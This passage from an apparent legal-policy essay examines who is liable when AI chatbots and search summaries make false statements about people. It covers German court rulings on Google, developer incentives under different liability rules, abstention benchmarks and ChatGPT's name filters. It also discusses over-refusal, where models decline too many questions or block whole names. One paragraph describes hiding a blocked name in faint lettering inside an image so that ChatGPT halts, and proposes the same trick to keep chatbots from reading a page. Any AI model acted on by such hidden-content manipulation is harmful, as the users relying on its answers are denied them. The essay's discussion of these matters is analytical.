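The courts' descriptions of readers may be easier to reconcile. A person can understand that an Overview is a summary and still believe what it says without opening a link. Their understanding that it is a summary matters to whether Google seems to be selling perfume, while their belief in what it says matters to whether an accusation damages somebody's reputation. But the Berlin finding that users don't expect any content of Google's own is hard to reconcile with the Munich finding that the Overview was Google's own content. Both courts relied on their own idea of an average reader, and neither judgment cites a survey of users.

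Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and sees support for it in the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which doesn't treat every output as authored by the provider. This support is weak because rules about labelling and managing risks needn't determine who is liable for libel. The Munich court had already observed that the EU's AI Act leaves existing remedies in place and adds only the option of complaining to a regulator.

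### Other German rulings

A doctor's case in Aachen is closer to Tasker's than either of these. The doctor had been a professor at a university hospital until the summer of 2026. In August, a colleague noticed that a search for the doctor's name and the German word for suspension produced an answer in Google's AI Mode about a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor. The doctor complained the same day, but Google said it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter in September didn't help either. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), the court issued an injunction on 24 September, less than four weeks after the colleague's discovery.

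The Aachen judges expressly followed the Munich court's view of generated text and held Google responsible for answers from the AI search it provides. Because they also relied on Google's refusal to act after two notices, the order does not settle whether Google would have been liable before the first complaint.

One part of their reasoning is doubtful. Pfitzer quotes them as saying that Google could have put the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would then have recognised the statements as false. But a model may agree with an objection simply because a user makes it. Comparing the answer with the source pages, as the Munich court proposed, would be a better check, provided someone also confirms which professor each page is about.

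Three other courts had ruled before Munich, on different legal grounds. Vetrugno reports that Hamburg applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication, so its case is the closest of the three to libel. Frankfurt accepted in principle that a company could be liable for false AI answers under competition law. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains the theory that an error in an AI summary can unfairly hinder a business, especially if users read the summary instead of visiting websites. Hamm based a similar duty on the law of unfair competition.

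| Court | Date and docket | Area of law | Result on AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 10 September 2025, 2-06 O 271/25 | competition law | liability possible in principle |
| Hamburg | 23 September 2025, 324 O 461/25 | personality rights | those rights apply to a chatbot's fabrication |
| Hamm | 12 May 2026, 4 UKl 3/25 | unfair competition | a duty comparable to Munich's |
| Munich I | 28 May 2026, 26 O 869/26 | companies' personality rights | Google directly liable for the Overviews |
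| Berlin II | 1 June 2026, 52 O 62/26 eV | trademarks and unfair competition | no trademark use by Google, no competitive relationship |
| Aachen | 24 September 2026, 8 O 268/26 | personality rights | Google responsible for a mix-up in AI Mode |

Vetrugno sees these rulings, except those from Berlin and Aachen, as converging on the principle that a company owns what its generative system produces. They do point that way, but "owns" covers several different duties. The Frankfurt theory would be of little use to Tasker unless the AI's provider had the market power that competition law requires. A court protecting fair competition also need not decide who the author of a sentence is.

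### The appeals in December 2026

Google announced in June that it would appeal the Munich judgment, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported. The company told The Decoder that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way Overviews display web content. No appeal decision seems to have appeared by early December.

A higher court could use that description of the case to reach a compromise, upholding the injunction for the false connection, which no source supported, but taking a different view of the reworded reviews. Google would still lose on the most damaging claims, but faithful summaries might get some of the protection that search results have.

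The Munich appeal can't reach the Federal Court of Justice, because German injunction proceedings end at the higher regional court. The publishers or Google would need a full lawsuit to take the dispute further. The same limit applies to the Berlin and Aachen cases.

In the Hamm case, by contrast, the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court, Germany's highest civil court. Vetrugno expects the Federal Court to revisit who is responsible for generated text. But the Hamm court decided the case under unfair competition law, so the Federal Court's ruling might not settle whether a private person like Tasker must complain before the company becomes liable.

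## How each rule would change what developers do about false statements

If a developer becomes liable only after a complaint, it has little financial reason to prevent false statements about people who never complain. If it has to pay for every false statement, preventing its model from discussing people may be cheaper than checking what the model writes about them. The decision about whose statement an output is will therefore also affect what users read about other people.

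### What a better check is worth to a developer

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, starts with someone who can make an accident less likely by spending money on care. Let x be that spending, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident causes. The best outcome for society is the lowest total of

x + p(x)h

Suppose a developer spends x on precautions, and false statements then cause harm h with probability p(x). A developer that has to pay for all the harm minimises x + p(x)h, which is also the total cost to society, so it chooses the level of care that is best for everyone. If the law makes it pay only a share s of the harm, it minimises x + s·p(x)h instead, and buys a precaution only if the precaution costs less than s times the expected harm it prevents.

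Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions a year about tradespeople, and 1,000 of the answers contain a false accusation that costs somebody $10,000 in lost business. The total harm is $10 million a year. A program that checks accusations against their sources would cost $2 million a year and prevent 600 of the 1,000 losses, or $6 million of harm. With these invented numbers, the check is clearly worth its cost.

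| Rule | Harm the developer pays for | What the check saves the developer | Does it buy the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $10 million | $6 million | Yes |
| Liability after notice | $1 million | $0.6 million | No |
| Liability shared with users, 20% to the developer | $2 million | $1.2 million | No |
| Immunity | nothing | nothing | No |

The row on notice assumes that 100 of the 1,000 accusations repeat one the victim has already reported, and that the check catches the same proportion of those repeats. Under shared liability, the developer buys the check once its share of the liability exceeds one third, since a third of $6 million is $2 million.

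A developer might buy the check under any of these rules to protect its reputation. But a homeowner who believes a false accusation about a roofer usually hires another one and never learns the truth, so customers may not notice whether the developer bought the check.

American libel law would rarely impose full liability in this sense, because a private figure like Tasker has to prove negligence. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can lead to the same level of care. If a court treats the check as reasonable care, a developer that spends $2 million on it owes nothing for the 400 accusations that still get through, while one that skips it risks paying for all 1,000. But the court has to know which precautions were worth taking, whereas under full liability it only has to measure the harm. If plaintiffs bring no evidence about precautions, as in *Walters*, a negligence rule works much like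 immunity.

The rule for public figures is closer to liability after notice, because a complaint is often the only way to show what the company knew.

### When users pay part of the bill

Some economists think the user should bear all the liability under certain conditions. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model a company that sells predictions to a user whose decision may injure a third party. In this model, full user liability gives the best result if the user judges the tool's accuracy correctly, because a liable user will pay less for an inaccurate tool, so the company loses money by selling one.

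The result changes if users overestimate the tool's accuracy. The company can then exploit their mistake, and making the company bear part of the liability can bring the tool's accuracy closer to the best level, though not always. Chatbots seem to fit this case better. The homeowner may pay nothing for the answer, probably doesn't expect to be sued for repeating it, and can't tell that the system introduced errors into two of its three sentences.

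The model also assumes that both parties can pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) considers cases where one of them can't, and proposes joint and several liability when a deployer and a user have both been careless with generative AI. Its experiment with mock jurors suggests that jurors are unlikely to find an innocent deployer at fault just to make sure the victim gets paid.

This rule would also change the developer's calculation. If half of the users at fault couldn't pay, a developer with 20% of the fault would pay for about 60% of the harm. The developer would buy the check because it would save $3.6 million.

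### Seven ways to respond

A developer can reduce what it owes in several ways that have little to do with accuracy:

| Response | When it pays | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking accusations against their sources | full liability; negligence, if courts expect the check | fewer false accusations |
| Declining to answer when unsure | full liability; negligence, if courts expect it | fewer false statements and some lost true ones |
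| Refusing to discuss named people | liability after notice; full liability, if the answers earn little | true and false statements both disappear |
| Quoting instead of paraphrasing | immunity limited to other people's content | fewer new errors, but a false source stays false |
| Citing pages for show | any rule under which a link counts as a source | none |
| Adding disclaimers | any rule under which a warning excuses the error | none, though some readers may be more careful |
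| Avoiding knowledge of errors | liability after notice; actual malice | errors last longer |

If the chatbot quotes the complaint about the rain and names the customer, liability moves to the customer, but the homeowner also learns that the complaint is one person's opinion of the firm. A decorative link or a general warning is much less useful to the homeowner. Courts can discourage decorative links by checking whether the cited page supports the sentence, as in the audits of AI Overviews. They have less reason to discourage general warnings if, like Cason in *Walters*, they count them as evidence of care.

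Avoiding knowledge is the most worrying response, because a rule that encourages it penalizes the testing that would find errors. Suppose a developer tests its model with the names of 500 senators and governors and finds that it makes false accusations against 20 of them. If the developer releases the model before fixing all 20, it has produced the evidence of actual malice that those politicians would need. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against running the test. No published evidence shows that any developer has followed such advice, though a developer that had would be unlikely to disclose it.

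### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

Kalai and colleagues blamed a lot of invention on tests that reward guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found the same problem in four common benchmarks and added that it gets worse when developers also use a benchmark for training. The usual remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs k points and declining scores zero, then answering makes sense only when the probability of being right is at least

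k / (k + 1)

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) sets k at 4 when scoring commercial systems that answer from retrieved documents, so a system should answer only if it is at least 80% sure.

Liability puts a price on wrong answers in the same way. Immunity corresponds to k = 0, where a wrong guess costs nothing, and full liability to a very large k. Suppose the developer in the example earns $3 million from ten million answers, or 30 cents each. If a false accusation costs it $10,000, it should include an accusation only when it is about 99.997% sure. Few newspapers could meet that standard, and applying it would remove nearly every true warning along with the false ones.

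It is also hard to make a model respond sensibly to a penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, told them the penalty for a wrong answer (from 1 to 100 points), and let them decline to answer. The models almost never declined, and their rate of wrong answers barely changed as the penalty rose. Developers therefore can't rely on a system prompt instruction to reduce wrong answers, at least with models of that generation.

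Penalising wrong answers in training changes a model's behaviour, but too high a penalty can stop it answering at all. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems. At one penalty, answering scored better than skipping if the model was right more than 75% of the time. Its accuracy rose past that level during training, and it kept answering 94% of the problems. A much higher penalty raised the threshold to 90%, and the model reached only 77% and 80% accuracy in two runs. In both, it learned to skip every problem instead of just the hard ones. This was one small model doing arithmetic, so the result only hints at what a harsh libel rule might do to a commercial chatbot.

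Other tests show how much the trade-off varies. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models to describe people, places and other named things. Llama-3.1-8B declined more questions than Gemma-2-9B without giving fewer accurate descriptions. Both were accurate in 38.8% of cases, but Llama hallucinated in 30% and Gemma in 59%, because Llama declined more of the remaining questions. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions, which the researchers consider too many.

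*Know2Guess* (2026) reports separately how often models decline questions they should decline and how often they decline questions they should try to answer. Qwen3-8B declined all of the first kind, but also 36% of the second. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B declined 94% of the first kind and under 4% of the second. A developer can therefore have a model decline most of the questions it should without declining many it should try to answer, and Tasker's lawyer could use a comparison like this to show what reasonable care looks like.

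None of these differences between models is known to come from a legal rule. The developers may have wanted better scores or fewer embarrassing mistakes.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

The clearest documented response to legal threats is a crude filter on names. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off a conversation whenever it had to write the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A filter outside the model stopped the answer before it reached the user. Software developers who used OpenAI's models directly had no trouble with the names, so the company had changed only ChatGPT.

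The first name that ChatGPT was blocked from writing was probably that of Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed corporate misconduct. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he went to prison for bribery, so he threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. In April 2023, OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and by the middle of that year ChatGPT could no longer write his name at all. The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating the accusation, but it also stopped ChatGPT from telling users that Hood was the whistleblower.

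The reasons for the other blocks are less certain. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor, and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that Turley said he had never sued. According to Ars Technica, he also said OpenAI had never contacted him. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained online how to ask OpenAI to delete personal data. Zittrain, another law professor, had made no known complaint. ChatGPT did write the name of Mark Walters, who was suing OpenAI at the time.

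Techdirt argued that Ars Technica was guessing about the motive for the filter. The Ars Technica reporter replied in the comments that the filter clearly dated from the Hood settlement. The reporter seems right about Hood, but if blocks simply followed legal threats, the filter would have blocked Walters's name and not Zittrain's.

OpenAI called the "David Mayer" block a glitch and removed it. While it lasted, it affected everyone with that name, so a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Blocks also let people sabotage the system. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside hid the name in faint lettering inside an image of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the image. A roofer who wanted to keep chatbots from reading a page of bad reviews might hide a blocked name there.

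Name blocks make financial sense under liability after notice. In the example, blocking the name of everyone who complains might cost $100,000 a year and remove the whole $1 million of liability, far less than the $2 million check would cost. The blocks would not prevent the other 900 false accusations. Techdirt calls them perhaps the cheapest way to avoid nuisance threats, but argues that they can't last as complaints increase.

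Full liability could also make the developer stop answering questions about tradespeople, even when the answers are worth more than they cost. Suppose that readers gain $9 million a year from these answers and the developer earns $3 million. Under full liability, the developer would pay $2 million for the check and $4 million for the false accusations it misses. That $6 million is more than the developer earns, so it would stop answering, and answers worth $12 million in total would be lost. Under negligence, it would pay only for the check and would keep answering.

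Shavell reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about how much of an activity people engage in. In his basic model, full liability produces the right amount and negligence produces too much. But in that model the person causing the risk gets the whole benefit of the activity, while most of the benefit of a chatbot's answer probably goes to the reader. If the developer earned more than $6 million from these answers, it would pay for the check and keep answering under either rule.

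In *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, Manic (2026) predicts that the Munich judgment will make answer engines more cautious, so they will stop naming ambiguous businesses. That would include Tasker, because of his namesake. The prediction is reasonable and comes from a writer on search marketing, but no data support it yet.

### What nobody has measured

Almost everything said about how developers respond to liability is inference. Nobody seems to have compared a chatbot's answers about people before and after a ruling. The German cases offered a good opportunity to do this. A researcher could have asked Google the same questions about small businesses from Munich and from Vienna, before and after the judgment of 28 May 2026, and counted how many answers appeared, how many named the business, and how many were false. The results could have shown whether answers in Germany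 became more accurate after the judgment or only rarer. The answers from before the judgment are now available only if somebody happened to save them.

Evidence on complaints is just as limited. Developers don't appear to publish how many people report false statements, how long corrections take, or how often they correct an answer instead of suppressing it. The available evidence comes from plaintiffs such as Keene and the Munich publishers. Their cases reached court because the complaint process failed, so they are little help in understanding complaints that succeeded.

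### A standard for statements

Each of these rules depends on who made a statement or what somebody knew about it. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging the statement itself. Under this standard, AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. An evaluator would consider what information the system had, how well AI systems of the time understood the subject, and how much certainty the subject demands, but not why the system made the statement.

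They considered requiring honesty instead, so that a system would state only what it believes. But nobody can reliably tell what a model believes, and a model rewarded in training for false statements could come to believe them and so satisfy the rule. Under their own standard, a system could nearly always stay silent or give an appropriately cautious answer.

The standard gives different results from Section 230. The fraud sentence fails because nothing the system had seen supported it. The licence sentence fails if AI systems at the time could have noticed that the two pages were about men in different states. The complaint about the rain could also fail, even though someone else wrote it. Evans and colleagues excuse a falsehood taken from a misleading source only if there was good reason to trust the source, and one anonymous review is a poor reason to state as fact that a firm abandons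 houses. The system would meet the standard if it instead wrote "One customer complains that..."

The developer would be responsible for falsehoods that arise because the system doesn't aim reliably at the truth, and anyone whose instructions made the system less truthful would be responsible for the falsehoods that result. Penalties would rise steeply with the seriousness of the falsehood. The victim wouldn't have to prove harm, because Evans and colleagues think it will often be easier to check a statement than to trace its effects. To apply the standard, certifiers would test systems before release, and adjudicators would rule on disputed statements afterwards.

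They recognised that developers might add caveats to every sentence, but expected this to irritate users so much that they would choose other systems. That seems right for caveats within sentences, but companies have found that readers readily tolerate a small notice under every answer. A bigger danger, which they discuss at length, is that a government or political movement could take control of the evaluators and use them for censorship. They suggest publishing the reasoning behind the evaluators' decisions and treating many of those decisions as provisional.

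Feasibility is also hard to judge if only a few companies build the best systems. Evans and colleagues would judge it by comparing a system with other AI systems. Goldman's objection to *Walters*, that a dominant company sets the standard courts hold it to, could also be raised against this approach.

Parts of this plan now exist. It included organisations that would try to get released systems to state falsehoods and then publish the results, and NewsGuard and the public broadcasters do roughly that. Software such as HallOumi can check thousands of sentences against sources. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* measures how often products decline to answer when they aren't given the scoring rules, so it tests what customers get. But no certifier or adjudicator with power over developers seems to have emerged. A court could still use the standard to define negligence, without any new institution.

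### What immunity would protect

The example partly supports immunity, which on these numbers is better than full liability, though much worse than a negligence rule that leads the developer to buy the check. An immune developer that skips the check causes $10 million of harm but still provides answers worth $12 million, while a fully liable developer that stops answering provides nothing.

Small developers have a further reason to want it, because defending a lawsuit costs a small company about as much as a large one. A developer with a hundredth of the traffic would cause about $100,000 of harm a year. A check might cost it proportionately less, particularly if it used free software, but a single lawsuit could cost it more than a year's harm, even if it won.

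The strongest argument is that developers would have little reason to defend accurate criticism of powerful people. A newspaper that has spent months investigating a politician has a reason to defend its story in court, but a developer earns 30 cents from an answer that repeats it. Assessing a lawyer's letter costs thousands of dollars, so the developer will be tempted to block the politician's name whether or not the story is true. Evans and colleagues give "Yes, Mr. Jones has been committing fraud" as an example of a statement that somebody might want suppressed. Hood's complaint was justified, but the same filter would have protected a man who really had taken bribes just as well. Liability after notice makes this problem worse, because a complaint costs almost nothing to send.

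These arguments support protecting answers that fairly report a source much better than they support immunity for invented accusations. Many American states already have anti-SLAPP laws, which let a defendant end a weak suit over public issues early and, in many cases, recover its legal fees. Applying these laws to chatbot answers would help a developer whose chatbot repeats a true story about a politician, but would not end Tasker's claim about the invented fraud.

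### The bills, as of December 2026

Congress has passed no general law on liability for generated text. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills, listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 as enacted by mid-June. The act's notice duty requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, but it doesn't apply to libel.

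The most direct proposal on Section 230 was the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2023. It would have replaced developers' possible immunity with ordinary libel law, which for Tasker means a negligence standard. The bill did not distinguish between invented and copied text, so developers would also have lost their protection for the complaint about the rain. It was blocked, and American Action Forum reports that opponents argued it would harm innovation and American competitiveness.

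In September 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. According to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that individuals could bring their own suits within four years, even over harm from before the law took effect. Applying the law retroactively can't change what developers have already done, which is one reason to doubt that provision.

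Liability for careless design would encourage developers to add checks, while liability over warnings could encourage more disclaimers. Supporters quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* say that product law has covered everything from car brakes to aspirin. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warns that the bill would set American AI back. The bill was still at the "introduced" stage in August 2026.

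*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That matters to Tasker, a third party to the homeowner's conversation. Trahan released the draft in October 2026, a month before the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Democrats are preparing bills for January that cover company liability, among other subjects.

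*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a different law that a bipartisan group of senators has been negotiating. The law would override state AI laws and give developers a duty of care, but only to prevent catastrophic risks. No text was public in September. The duty of care wouldn't help a libelled roofer, and the override could block state bills that might help.

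New Jersey is considering two such bills. Assembly Bill A5607 comes closest to the full liability of the example, because a provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. But *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) quotes the bill's central duty as ensuring that chatbots don't "cause injury to a user", and Tasker isn't the user. The bill passed one committee on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention, and was before the Appropriations Committee in mid-November. The other bill, A5090, was also still in committee. It would fine platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct, with a defence for companies that made reasonable efforts.

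Obidzinski and Oytana note that the European Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI Liability Directive in February 2025. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) finds it unclear how the liability rules of the Digital Services Act apply to chatbots used for search, and predicts that courts will take as long to settle this as they did for search engines, more than a decade. That leaves courts to decide case by case what developers must do after a complaint. In Munich, the court expected Google to compare an Overview with its sources once someone had complained.

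A5090's defence is the nearest of these proposals to a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company as long as it takes specified steps. A safe harbour for false statements about people could require the developer to correct a statement promptly after a complaint. But if a name block counted as a correction, the developer in the example would spend its $100,000 on blocks and skip the check. To prevent this, the law could require the developer to run a tested check on accusations before anyone complains, and to replace a false statement with a true one where it can. The law could also protect a developer that keeps an accurate statement online after a complaint. If a developer fixed the errors it found in internal tests, the law could bar plaintiffs from using those tests as evidence of malice. The developer would then pay $2 million for the check and a little more for handling complaints,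 and would have no reason to stop answering. The victims of the 400 accusations the check misses would get a correction but no money.
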